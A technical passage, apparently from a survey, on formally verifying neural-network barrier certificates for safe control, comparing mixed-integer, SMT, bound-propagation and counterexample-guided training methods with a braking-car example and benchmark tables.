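The rate Ḃ depends on the slope of B, and a ReLU network has no slope at its kinks. The kinks fill no volume, so one might hope to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example why this is unsafe. The system has two state variables and an unlimited input u:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. Its region is a diamond with its top corner at (0, 1). On each straight side the input affects B directly, so a large enough input in the right direction stops B from rising. At the top corner, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input is. The condition requires u ≤ −5 just to the right of the corner and u ≥ 5 just to the left, and no input satisfies both.

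The failure extends beyond the corner. From any state inside the diamond with x₂ above 0.2, x₂ keeps growing, and no input can keep the system inside. A verifier that checked only the straight sides would have certified all these states.

A correct test checks which way the system moves. A general form of Nagumo's theorem says that a region is invariant if, at every boundary point, the system moves into the region or along its edge. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to derive an exact condition for kinks, the points where several linear pieces meet. At such a point, there must be at least one piece and one allowed input for which the system moves within that piece and B does not rise on it. *SEEV* (2024) builds on this condition and so distinguishes counterexamples within a linear piece from counterexamples at kinks. Ren and colleagues note that the test can take a lot of computation,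 because n pieces that share a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

Ren and colleagues prove that these combinations are unnecessary when the policy is fixed and the closed-loop motion has no jumps. It is then enough to check, for each piece that contains a stretch of the boundary, that Ḃ calculated with that piece's slope is never positive on the stretch, including its ends. At a kink, the check must hold with the slope of every such piece that meets there. The repaired function passes at 10 m/s, where the gap shrinks at 10 m/s and full braking reduces N at 10 m/s with the lower slope and 20 m/s with the upper one.

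The diamond fails the same test because it requires u ≤ −5 on one side of the corner and u ≥ 5 on the other, and no continuous policy can satisfy both. The "some input" condition held on both sides only because it allowed the input to jump at the corner.

Some earlier verifiers avoided the difficulty by assigning the ReLU function a slope at its kink. Ren and colleagues object that the theorem behind the slope test requires a smooth function. The single neuron B = max(0, −d) shows the danger. It is zero at every state where the car has not yet crashed. If the slope at the kink counts as zero, then Ḃ = 0 throughout the region and the inequality holds, even for a car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from the obstacle. Ren and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming that B is strictly negative inside the region, in the convention used here.

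Wang and colleagues avoid kinks by using the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. The slope must still be nonzero on the boundary, but they don't verify this condition because they expect it to almost never fail. That expectation is reasonable for trained networks in general, but it doesn't prove that the condition holds for a particular network. The discrete-time condition V(f_π(x)) ≤ 0 doesn't involve the slope, so it can be used even when the network has kinks.

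## How solvers check the conditions

A few lines of algebra were enough to prove the conditions for the repaired braking function. Trained networks have far too many linear pieces to check the conditions by hand, so a program has to check them. It usually searches for a counterexample, such as a state x with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f_π(x)) > 0, and either finds one or shows that none exists.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no decision. It is sound if its proofs are always right, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can evaluate the network at the reported state and at the next one. A proof covers infinitely many states, so confidence in it depends on the solver's method and arithmetic.

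### Mixed-integer linear programming

Solving a linear program means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and computers can do this quickly even when the list is very long. A ReLU network is not linear, but it becomes linear once we fix which neurons are active. A mixed-integer linear program therefore adds one variable per neuron, which must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active).

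Yang and colleagues first combine the two functions in a condition into one network with two outputs. For forward invariance, the outputs are y₁ = V(x) and y₂ = V(f_π(x)), and the solver looks for a state with y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ > 0. For constraint satisfaction, y₂ is h(x). Everything between the state and the outputs must be piecewise linear, including the policy, the dynamics and the constraint. If the dynamics are not piecewise linear, a ReLU network can replace them, but the proof then applies only to that network.

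The original braking candidate, which failed, shows how this works. At speeds from 0.8 to 20 m/s, a tenth of a second of full braking changes the speed to v − 0.8 and the gap to d − 0.1v + 0.04. (A slower car stops within the step and covers a distance that is quadratic in v, so that case needs a separate line of algebra.) The two outputs are

y₁ = 0.625v + 1.25r₁ − d and y₂ = 0.725v + 1.25r₂ − d − 0.54,

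where r₁ = max(0, v − 10) and r₂ = max(0, v − 10.8) are the two ReLU neurons. For a neuron r = max(0, z) whose input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the program contains a binary variable δ and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The only solution is r = z if δ = 1 and r = 0 if δ = 0. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable, so tight limits on neuron inputs make the problem smaller. Yang and colleagues compute these limits by bound propagation, a method that can also verify certificates on its own.

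Two binary variables have four settings, but r₂ cannot be active while r₁ is inactive. Each of the other three gives an ordinary linear program. With the original candidate, y₂ reaches +0.46 m in all three, for example at 10 m/s and a gap of 6.25 m, so the solver returns a counterexample. With the repaired function, y₂ never exceeds −0.04 m. The solver then reports that the program has no solution, which proves the condition for these speeds.

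Larger networks have too many combinations of binary values to try one by one. The solver instead fixes a few binary variables, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and drops the whole branch if this looser problem has no solution. In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially. Yang and colleagues used value networks with 64 ReLU units. Each network appears twice in the invariance condition, so the condition contains 128 units, plus those in the policy and the dynamics. Verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. Yang and colleagues still preferred this basic method to more advanced verifiers, which are mostly designed for image classifiers and can be slower on small problems.

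Standard programs do not allow strict inequalities, so Yang and colleagues search for y₂ ≥ 0 instead of y₂ > 0. A state with y₂ = 0 then counts as a counterexample although it isn't one. They expect such cases to be rare and say that shrinking the region slightly usually removes them. But shrinking does not help for a car that brakes to a stop. A car standing on the boundary of the region stays there, so both outputs are zero, and the boundary of a smaller region also contains standing states. The engineer has to exclude standstill from the search and check it separately, which is easy because the car's state does not change.

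### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept a wider range of functions. An SMT solver takes a logical formula made of equations and inequalities and decides whether any values make it true. For a certificate, the formula is true when x is a counterexample. The formula does not have to be piecewise linear, so it may contain sines from the steering geometry or tanh functions from a smooth network.

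The reliability of a solver's answer depends on the functions involved. For polynomials, the solver Z3 can use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space into cells where no polynomial changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough. Ren and colleagues point out that verification is then both sound and complete. However, the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

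The solver dReal handles conditions that contain sines, exponentials or tanh. It searches for a state that violates the condition by repeatedly narrowing and splitting boxes of states. An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that no state in the searched region violates the condition. The other possible answer, "δ-satisfiable", means that a violation exists if every inequality may be off by a small amount δ, so the result may be a real counterexample or a near miss.

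A solver with tolerance δ cannot verify the repaired braking function, however small δ is. In continuous time, the function's rate of change under full braking is V̇ = −8N′(v) + v, which is exactly zero at 10 and 20 m/s, so a search for V̇ > 0 with any tolerance will accept these speeds. If the designer makes both slopes 4 per cent steeper, 1.3 and 2.6 instead of 1.25 and 2.5, V̇ never exceeds −0.4 m/s, and any δ below 0.4 allows a proof. Slack like this makes a certificate much easier to verify but slightly more cautious. Here, the required gap at 20 m/s increases from 37.5 m to 39 m.

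These solvers are slow. Every neuron adds a nonlinear equation, and a solver that computes over boxes loses information about how the neurons depend on one another, so it has to split the boxes many times. Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal on barrier networks with two layers of 64 tanh neurons. It took 11 minutes on one benchmark and 30 minutes on another, and it timed out on a third.

### Following the boundary

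The invariance condition that Ren and colleagues proved for a fixed policy concerns only the linear pieces that contain a stretch of the boundary. A verifier therefore has to list these pieces and can ignore the rest.

The program draws random states until it has one inside the region and one outside. It repeatedly halves the line between them until the two ends almost meet at the boundary. In the tiny box around these two points, nearly every neuron is either always active or always inactive. The program tries both possibilities for the rest until it finds a piece that the boundary crosses. It then solves a small linear program for each face of that piece to see where the boundary leaves it, and moves on to the neighbouring pieces. It stops when it finds no new ones.

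Within a piece, the slope of V is constant, so only one inequality about the dynamics remains to be checked. If the dynamics are linear, another linear program can check it. If they are nonlinear, an optimiser first looks for a state that violates the inequality, and if it finds none, dReal attempts a proof. For the original braking candidate, the boundary crosses two pieces, with V̇ = v − 5 on the lower one and V̇ = v − 15 on the upper one. V̇ reaches +5 m/s at v = 10 m/s on the lower piece and at v = 20 m/s on the upper piece, and either violation is enough to refute the candidate.

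Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can refute a ReLU barrier certificate as well as verify one. The earlier method of Zhang and colleagues has to give the optimiser a stricter condition than necessary, so a certificate can fail the test and still be valid. On 24 networks for four systems, the new method verified 17 and refuted 7. The earlier one verified 5, all for a system with two state variables. It left 13 undecided and crashed on 6.

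The running times rise steeply with the size of the network and the number of state variables:

| State variables | ReLU neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 s | verified |
| 2 | 96 | 95 s | verified |
| 4 | 32 | 88 s | verified |
| 4 | 48 | 2.8 hours | verified |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | verified |
| 6 | 24, in two layers | 8.6 hours | refuted |

With four state variables, increasing the number of neurons from 32 to 48 made the solver take more than 100 times as long. Networks of this size are small even for this field.

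The walk from piece to piece also requires a connected boundary, which a driving problem may not have. If the region surrounds an obstacle, it has an outer edge and a separate inner edge around the obstacle, and a walk along one never reaches the other. The program then needs a starting point on each edge, so someone has to know how many edges there are.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

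One can also compute guaranteed limits on a quantity for a whole range of states at once. For the repaired braking function, the quantity is V̇ = −8N′(v) + v, which must not be positive. Between 0 and 20 m/s, the slope N′ lies between 1.25 and 2.5, so −8N′ lies in [−20, −10], while v lies in [0, 20]. Adding the limits gives

V̇ ∈ [−20, 10],

which decides nothing. The upper limit of 10 combines the slope of the lower piece with the speed of 20 m/s, although the two never occur together. Splitting the range at 10 m/s removes this combination:

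- for speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, V̇ ∈ −10 + [0, 10] = [−10, 0];
- for speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, V̇ ∈ −20 + [10, 20] = [−10, 0].

The value cannot be positive in either half, so the condition holds for every speed in the range. This is a minimal example of branch and bound, in which the solver computes limits, splits any range where they are inconclusive, and repeats.

If the program had split at 8 m/s instead, the upper part would still contain the kink at 10 m/s, and its limits would be [−12, 10]. Any range that extends from below 10 m/s to a speed b above it has an upper limit of b − 10, which is positive however short the range is, so a program that never split exactly at the kink would run forever on a true condition. Verifiers for ReLU networks can avoid this by splitting on whether a neuron is active or inactive, which here means splitting at exactly 10 m/s. The steeper function, with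 slopes of 1.3 and 2.6, doesn't need this precision, because its limits prove the condition once b is 10.4 m/s or less.

Simple limits like these quickly become loose in deeper networks. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For speeds between 0 and 20 m/s, the neuron max(0, v − 10) lies between the lines 0 and v/2, so N(v) lies between 1.25v and 1.875v. At 10 m/s, N is therefore between 12.5 and 18.75 m, while simple limits for the whole range give only 0 to 37.5 m.

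For a network with many layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only a linear function of the state remains. The smallest value of this function on a box is at a corner and takes almost no time to compute. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) builds on this method. Graphics processors can compute the limits for many branches in parallel, which is the main reason the method scales to large networks.

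The lower line of a ReLU neuron may have any slope between 0 and 1, and the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the limits it computes. It also accounts for earlier splits when computing those limits. Shi and colleagues extended it to curved functions, for which zero is no longer the natural place to split. Their program precomputes a table of the split points that leave the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. For a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, their method raised the share of verified test cases from 4 to 60 per cent.

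This may make it possible to verify DeepReach's sine networks, but a certificate has to satisfy its conditions on the whole state space. Shi and colleagues' test cases were much easier in this respect, because they mostly check that a classifier's answer stays the same in a small neighbourhood of a given input.

The same reservation applies to the field's annual competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers use standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, and teams must choose their settings before they see the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the organisers again ran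 all tools themselves. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2023 and 2024.

The two-output construction turns a certificate condition into a network with linear limits on its inputs and outputs, which is a form these tools accept. But Yang and colleagues object that established benchmarks cover only neighbourhoods of data points or part of a state space. A tool's high overall rank on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it is fast on certificates. They published Cersyve-9 to fill this gap, with nine control tasks that have two to six state variables.

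### Linear bounds for control barrier functions

For a control barrier function B, a verifier has to show that at every state in the region, some allowed input gives Ḃ + γB ≤ 0. Ḃ contains the network's slope multiplied by the dynamics. In a smooth network, this slope changes from state to state and is itself a product with one factor per layer. Ordinary linear bound propagation can't handle products of two uncertain numbers. Vertovec and colleagues solved this problem in 2025.

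They use an old trick from optimisation, McCormick relaxation. If x is at least x_l and y is at least y_l, then (x − x_l)(y − y_l) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x_l·y + y_l·x − x_l·y_l.

If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 5, the product xy is at least 3x + y − 3, which is linear in x and y. At x = 1.5 and y = 4, the product is 6 and the linear bound gives 5.5, while the lower limit for the whole range is 3.

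The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and their counterparts in higher dimensions. On each simplex, it bounds the network, its slope and the dynamics above and below by linear functions, and sets each control input to whichever end of its allowed range is better. This produces a single linear inequality, and if that inequality holds on the simplex, so does the true condition. A second inequality, built from the opposite bounds, can prove that the condition fails somewhere. If neither test succeeds, the method splits the simplex at its longest edge and tests the pieces.

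Vertovec and colleagues tested six networks of tanh neurons for systems with two to four state variables, including a drone that has to avoid an obstacle and a cart that balances a pole. They used an ordinary desktop computer with a modest graphics card and gave dReal the same networks:

| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
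| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | no result |

Where both programs finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster, although some of the speedup probably comes from the graphics card. The method verified all six networks on the entire state space, so the table doesn't show how quickly it refutes a bad one. The network in the last row is no larger than the one in the first row, but it required about 2,000 times as many regions. Most of the splitting happens where B or the invariance condition is close to zero, and large simplices are enough elsewhere.

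### Verification over many steps

Branch and bound can also follow a vehicle and its neural controller over many time steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with a program called CLIPPER. CLIPPER encloses the nonlinear dynamics between planes and treats the enclosed dynamics as further nodes in the controller's network, so linear bounds pass through both, and across several steps at once if necessary. If the bounds are too loose, the program can split a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. With the same number of branches, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the initial states alone.

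Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 test problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural controllers. Eight of the specifications hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It failed to prove the other two, which involve a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task. For the four false specifications, it computed enclosures of the reachable states. Counting both proofs and enclosures as solutions, the closest competitor, CORA, solved eight of the 12 problems, and OvertPoly, which uses a mixed-integer encoding, solved four.

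| Task | State variables | Controller | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 ReLU | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | 4 | 1 layer of 500 ReLU | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 sigmoid | 3.5 s | inconclusive | unsupported |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 layers of 64 ReLU, tanh output | 865 s | 265 s | unsupported |

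CORA is faster on the car model and the navigation task, probably because CLIPPER describes sets of states as boxes, which fit badly when the vehicle turns.

These proofs are weaker than a certificate. The cruise control result covers only five seconds from a narrow range of starting states, and without an invariant set it guarantees nothing after that. The same program could in principle check a certificate by adding V to the end of a single step, but Akinwande and colleagues didn't test this.

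They also returned to an emergency braking system with a camera-based controller. Earlier work had left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells in its state space undecided, and CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them. For 1,105 of these, calculating how far the car could travel at the weakest braking the controller can command was enough, without analyzing the network. Large perception networks remain very hard for these tools.

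### What each method accepts and returns

The table below compares the methods by what researchers have done with them. Each dimension listed is the largest for which the named work reports a proof.

| Method | Work | Activation functions | Dynamics | State variables | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Yang and colleagues | piecewise linear | piecewise linear | 6 | proof or counterexample |
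| dReal, on one linear piece at a time | Ren and colleagues | piecewise linear | linear or nonlinear | 6 | proof, counterexample or near miss |
| Linear bounds on simplices | Vertovec and colleagues | tanh, sigmoid, ReLU | nonlinear, but linear in the input | 4 | proof, counterexample or undecided |
| Closed-loop branch and bound | Akinwande and colleagues | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | nonlinear | 6 | proof for a limited time, counterexample or undecided |

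All of these methods can also run out of time. Their speeds are hard to compare because each group used its own systems and networks. Mixed-integer programs suit small ReLU networks and give definite answers, while linear bounds have worked on the largest certificate networks in the table.

### Why running times grow so fast

In general, a better algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential growth. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 result that computing exact bounds for a neural network is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method for finding one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

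Many networks are easier to check than this worst case. In the car model with 500 ReLU neurons, Akinwande and colleagues found that only seven were undecided after a first pass, meaning their input could still change sign. The others behaved like linear functions, and the program never had to split on a neuron. The number of undecided neurons, which depends on the weights and the range of states, is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network.

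The work also grows with the number of state variables, as it does for grids. Halving a box seven times along each of six axes produces more than 4 × 10¹² smaller boxes. Branch and bound does better only if most of the space needs little splitting. It loses this advantage when a certificate satisfies its conditions by a small margin over much of the space.

A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved nor refuted the condition, even if it has covered 99 per cent of the state space. The remaining one per cent consists of the states that were hardest to check.

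### Rounding errors

The proofs are about real numbers, while computers usually calculate with about 7 or 16 significant digits. Mixed-integer solvers also accept small violations of their inequalities, typically around one millionth. Yang and colleagues explain that the solver therefore reports that no counterexample exists only if y₂ stays below zero by some margin. Errors in this direction affect completeness but not soundness, since the solver may reject a valid certificate but will not accept a bad one.

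Rounding can also, in principle, make the solver discard a branch that contains a real counterexample. Solvers can prevent this by rounding every limit outwards or by repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic, but both take extra time. Without such measures, an answer of "no counterexample" is very strong evidence but not a strict proof.

The network in the vehicle may also differ slightly from the verified one, because its hardware may add numbers in a different order or software may convert the network to a new format. In one of their comparisons, Akinwande and colleagues accepted a converted network that agreed with the original to within 10⁻⁴.

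A designer can guard against all of these errors by proving a stricter condition than necessary, for example y₂ ≤ −0.01 instead of y₂ ≤ 0. For the braking car in steps of 0.1 s, the repaired function has a margin of 4 cm at all speeds above 0.8 m/s, far more than any rounding error. In continuous time the same function has no margin at 10 and 20 m/s, so a single error in the last digit could make the solver reject it instead of proving it.

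## Training a network until the proof succeeds

A freshly trained certificate usually has many counterexamples, so a solver will reject it and return a state at which the network is wrong. Most methods therefore alternate between a learner, which trains a candidate, and a verifier, which tries to prove the two conditions. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds that state to the training data, trains the network further and submits it again. This loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, ends when the verifier finds no counterexample.

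The final proof is valid no matter how the network was trained, so training can use guesses, random samples and rules of thumb. A bad rule of thumb wastes time or shrinks the certified region, but it can't make a false proof pass.

### One counterexample at a time

The basic loop is very slow. Each solver call can take seconds to hours and returns a single violating state. Training on that state corrects the network mostly in the region around it, so the next call finds a violation somewhere else.

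Wang and colleagues trained a barrier network of 36 tanh neurons for a pendulum with two state variables, using an SMT solver to check the network and find counterexamples. Each round of verification took about 15 seconds and each counterexample took 1.34 seconds, which works out at 11 counterexamples per round. After 100 rounds and almost an hour and a half, there was still no proof, and 0.8 per cent of the test points violated the barrier condition.

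Their own verifier uses branch and bound. If a box is still undecided at the minimum size, its centre goes into the training data. A round took about as long as with the SMT solver but yielded around 4,000 states, and the proof succeeded after 20 minutes.

These states may not be violations. A box can remain unsettled because the bounds are too loose, even if it contains no violation, and training on its centre can then push a good state out of the region. The timings are also only for systems with two state variables.

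### Three stages

Yang and colleagues keep an exact solver but call it only after a much cheaper search has stopped finding violations. Their method has three stages:

1. Pre-training fits the network to the discounted value equation.
2. Adversarial training searches for counterexamples in batches and trains the network on them. In each round the program starts from 1,000 states inside the region and moves each one up to ten steps towards a violation.
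3. Verification-guided training begins when the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds. A mixed-integer solver then attempts the proof. If it returns a counterexample, that state joins the training data and the program goes back to stage 2.

They tested the method on their nine Cersyve-9 tasks. Two are small textbook problems, the double integrator and a pendulum that must stay near upright. In two others, a unicycle model and a point mass must avoid a round obstacle. The rest are a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a cart balancing a pole, a three-jointed robot arm next to a wall, a robot dog among obstacles, and a car keeping its lane. A ReLU network fitted to samples replaces any nonlinear dynamics or constraint. The backup policy is a linear controller with input limits in every task except the robot dog.

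Three additions make the loop fast enough to finish. The first speeds up the search, the second stops the region from collapsing, and the third makes the network easier to verify.

### Searching along the boundary

A program can search for an invariance counterexample by starting at a state inside the region and moving in the direction that raises the value at the next state fastest. The search has to stay inside the region, so the program shortens any step that would cross the boundary. Yang and colleagues found that such a search gets stuck.

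The original braking candidate shows why. On its lower piece, V̂ = 0.625v − d, and after 0.1 s of full braking the value is 0.725v − d − 0.54. If we plot 1 m/s and 1 m at the same length, the gradients of these two functions differ in direction by only 4 degrees, so the search meets the boundary almost at a right angle. If it arrives at 3 m/s, it finds no violation there, because violations begin at 5.4 m/s, and almost any further step in the same direction leaves the region.

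Boundary-guided backtracking turns the step as well as shortening it. If g is the uphill direction and the program has already cut the step s times, it tries a step proportional to

0.8^s · [ 0.5^s g + (1 − 0.5^s) b ].

The direction b is perpendicular to g and points back towards the inside of the region. After three cuts, g has a weight of 0.125, so the step runs nearly parallel to the boundary, but the value at the next state still rises a little. For the braking candidate, b points towards higher speeds and larger gaps, where the violations are.

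The gain from this search grows with the number of state variables. On the cart pole, training after the first stage took 83 seconds with this search and 4,590 seconds with plain shortening. On the robot arm, neither plain shortening nor an older method that returns to the boundary after every step had led to a proof after 100,000 rounds. With two state variables, the older method was as fast as this search.

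### Why the region shrinks

Training has to remove the violations that the search finds. For an invariance counterexample x, Yang and colleagues reduce V(f_π(x)) − V(x), the rise in value over one step. The braking candidate has a violation at 10 m/s and a gap of 6.25 m, where the value rises from 0 to 0.46. This rise depends on the slope of N at low speeds, and it disappears if training increases that slope from 0.625 to 1.2 without changing the extra slope above 10 m/s. But the value is then 12 − 6.25 = 5.75 both at this state and one step later. The state no longer counts as a violation because it is far outside the region.

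The new function happens to satisfy both conditions at all speeds up to 20 m/s, in steps of 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, it requires a gap of 36.5 m, compared with 25 m for the original candidate.

Yang and colleagues measure the damage by the share of truly safe states that the certificate still marks as safe, called coverage here. They estimate it by drawing random states and simulating the backup policy for 100 steps from each, but for the braking car one can calculate it exactly. With gaps of up to 100 m, the correction lowers coverage from 98.9 to 92.6 per cent. The drop is larger with gaps of up to 50 m, from 97.5 to 83.7 per cent, because fewer of the states are trivially safe. Coverage can therefore be compared between methods on the same task, but not between tasks.

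The remedy relies on a theorem. If a region satisfies both conditions, it still satisfies them after the addition of a state that meets the constraint and enters the region in one step under the backup policy. For example, according to the value of the corrected braking function, a car at 8 m/s with a gap of 9.5 m is 10 cm outside the region. After one braking step it is 10 cm inside, so its earlier state can safely be added to the region.

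Repeating this enough times would undo the shrinkage completely. A car at 20 m/s or less stops within 25 steps, and if it stops short of the obstacle, it is then in the region, so 25 exact rounds of additions would recover every safe state. A network with a single kink can't represent the resulting curved boundary, and larger networks can only approximate it more closely.

In each round of training, the program looks for such states among 1,000 random ones and lowers the values of any it finds. The theorem does not strictly apply during training, because the region is not yet valid and a state may enter a part of it that training later removes. Yang and colleagues argue that this rarely happens, since the pre-trained region is already roughly right and soon becomes smaller than the true one. The table compares the method's percentage coverage with that of the older remedy, which lowers the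 value at random states.

| Task | No remedy | Random states | Entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 67.1 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Point mass | 18.0 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Cart pole | 1.4 | 20.7 | 40.4 |
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |

Without a remedy, the robot arm's region became empty, so the solver's proof was trivial. Both remedies reached the same coverage on the arm, but the older one took about three times as many rounds (79,300 versus 25,200).

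### Fewer pieces, faster proofs

The solver's work depends largely on how many linear pieces the network has. Yang and colleagues estimate this number by counting the distinct patterns of active and inactive neurons at a million random states. The sample misses some pieces, but verification time rises roughly in proportion to the count.

They reduce the number of pieces during pre-training with a penalty they call activation pattern alignment. The program adds a little random noise to each training state and compares every neuron's input at the original and noisy states. If a neuron is active at one and inactive at the other, there is a kink between them, and the penalty pushes the two inputs towards the same sign. The penalty doesn't affect neurons that are active at both states or inactive at both. It cut the number of pieces by a factor of about five in the networks that model the dynamics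 and about four in the value networks.

With the penalty, the final proof on the unicycle took 12 seconds instead of 43 minutes. On the quadrotor it took 3 seconds, whereas training without the penalty exceeded the two-hour limit. Ordinary weight decay, which keeps all weights small, also helped a good deal. It was slightly faster than the penalty on the cart pole, but almost 50 times slower on the quadrotor.

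Having fewer pieces also makes a certificate more conservative, as with the braking car. Because a stronger penalty reduces both the number of pieces and the coverage in their networks, Yang and colleagues set it a hundred times weaker for the value network than for the dynamics.

### Results on the nine tasks

With all three additions, the loop ended in a proof on every task. The times below leave out pre-training and come from an eight-core desktop processor.

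| Task | State variables | Coverage (%) | Training after stage 1 (s) | Proof attempts | Final proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 94.0 | 29 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.2 | 31 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 91.1 | 175 | 1 | 12 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75.0 | 185 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 90.6 | 55 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Cart pole | 4 | 40.4 | 83 | 1 | 172 |
| Point mass | 4 | 59.4 | 322 | 4 | 48 |
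| Robot dog | 5 | 87.2 | 334 | 2 | 312 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40.3 | 854 | 15 | 5.5 |

The final proof for the robot arm is among the fastest, although this task has the most state variables. The arm's dynamics are linear, so the solver needs only a small fitted network for the constraint and none for the dynamics. The robot dog's dynamics exist only as a fitted network, and its proof took almost 60 times as long. The hard part of the arm task was finding the last violations. After about 10,000 rounds the search found hardly any, and most of the counterexamples then came from failed proofs. The coverage barely changed after that point, so nearly all of the shrinkage had happened earlier, while the network was still learning from thousands of violations at a time.

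For the robot dog, the verified network marks as unsafe the starting state that the earlier, unverified network had wrongly marked as safe. The region it marks as safe shifted rather than shrank, losing unsafe states on one side and gaining safe ones on the other.

Yang and colleagues also ran the loop without any of the three additions. It ran for more than two hours on the cart pole, the point mass and the robot dog, and it produced an empty region for the robot arm. The full method was roughly ten or more times faster on all but the two smallest tasks, and about 100 times faster on the quadrotor. They report a single figure per task with no spread between runs, even though new random starting weights can change the outcome considerably.

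### Enumerating whole violating regions

Whenever the local search misses the remaining violations, the program starts a computationally intensive proof that cannot succeed. Clement and colleagues therefore replaced this search with one that looks for regions of violations.

Listing these regions exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably much harder, so Clement and colleagues approximate them with decision trees, which divide the state space into boxes by splitting on one variable at a time. The program labels random states according to whether they break a condition, trains many trees on different samples of them, and keeps the boxes that the trees agree on. With high confidence, these boxes contain a chosen share of all violations, such as 95 per cent. The program then draws states from the boxes, checks each one exactly and trains only on real violations, so a badly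 placed box only wastes samples. When the boxes no longer yield enough violations, the program searches near those it has already found.

On the lower piece of the braking candidate, the violations form a thin slanted strip between 5.4 and 10 m/s. Even a single crude box helps to isolate them. About 7 per cent of the states in the smallest upright box around the strip are violations, compared with about one in 900 in the whole state space. The other 93 per cent of the box is useless for training, because boxes fit slanted and curved regions badly.

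Clement and colleagues compared their search with Yang and colleagues' method on four of the nine tasks, again using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They report means and standard deviations over three random seeds, although their text also mentions five certificates.

| Task | Coverage, local search (%) | Coverage, enumeration (%) | Time, local search (s) | Time, enumeration (s) |
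|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | 219 ± 39 | 108 ± 32 |
| Unicycle | 94.3 ± 1.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 5,793 ± 6,569 | 1,287 ± 823 |
| Cart pole | 45.9 ± 4.7 | 45.0 ± 4.8 | 8,326 ± 1,897 | 1,970 ± 1,058 |
| Robot arm | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 69.9 ± 2.2 | 7,955 ± 10,340 | 1,732 ± 404 |

Of these tasks, only the robot arm showed a clear gain in coverage, and the gain was large. The differences on the pendulum and the unicycle were tiny. Coverage did not improve on the cart pole, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the regions became larger on all benchmarks. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the task's curved boundaries, which their boxes follow only coarsely. On a new task with a small racing car, only enumeration produced a certificate before the time limit.

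I would be more careful with the times.

The standard deviation of the robot arm's run times is larger than their mean of 7,955 seconds. With three runs, this is possible only if one took more than five hours and the other two averaged about 2,000 seconds, not much longer than with enumeration. Enumeration therefore helps on this task mainly by avoiding a rare, very long run. That is useful, but three seeds are too few to tell how rare such runs are.

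The baseline is also much slower than in its original publication, where it took about three minutes on the unicycle and about 14 on the robot arm, both faster than enumeration. The hardware differed, and the newer times may include pre-training. Clement and colleagues also tuned both methods for high coverage and few solver calls rather than speed, which probably explains why their baseline covers more states than the original did and takes longer.

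A separate test supports the idea behind the method. Clement and colleagues drew the training states uniformly from the whole state space and changed nothing else. On the pendulum, uniform sampling took 1,934 rounds on average, compared with 1,563 for enumeration. On the robot arm, it had produced no proof after 5,000 rounds, while enumeration needed about 2,100. With six state variables, random states rarely land in the remaining regions of violation.

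### Learning the controller as well

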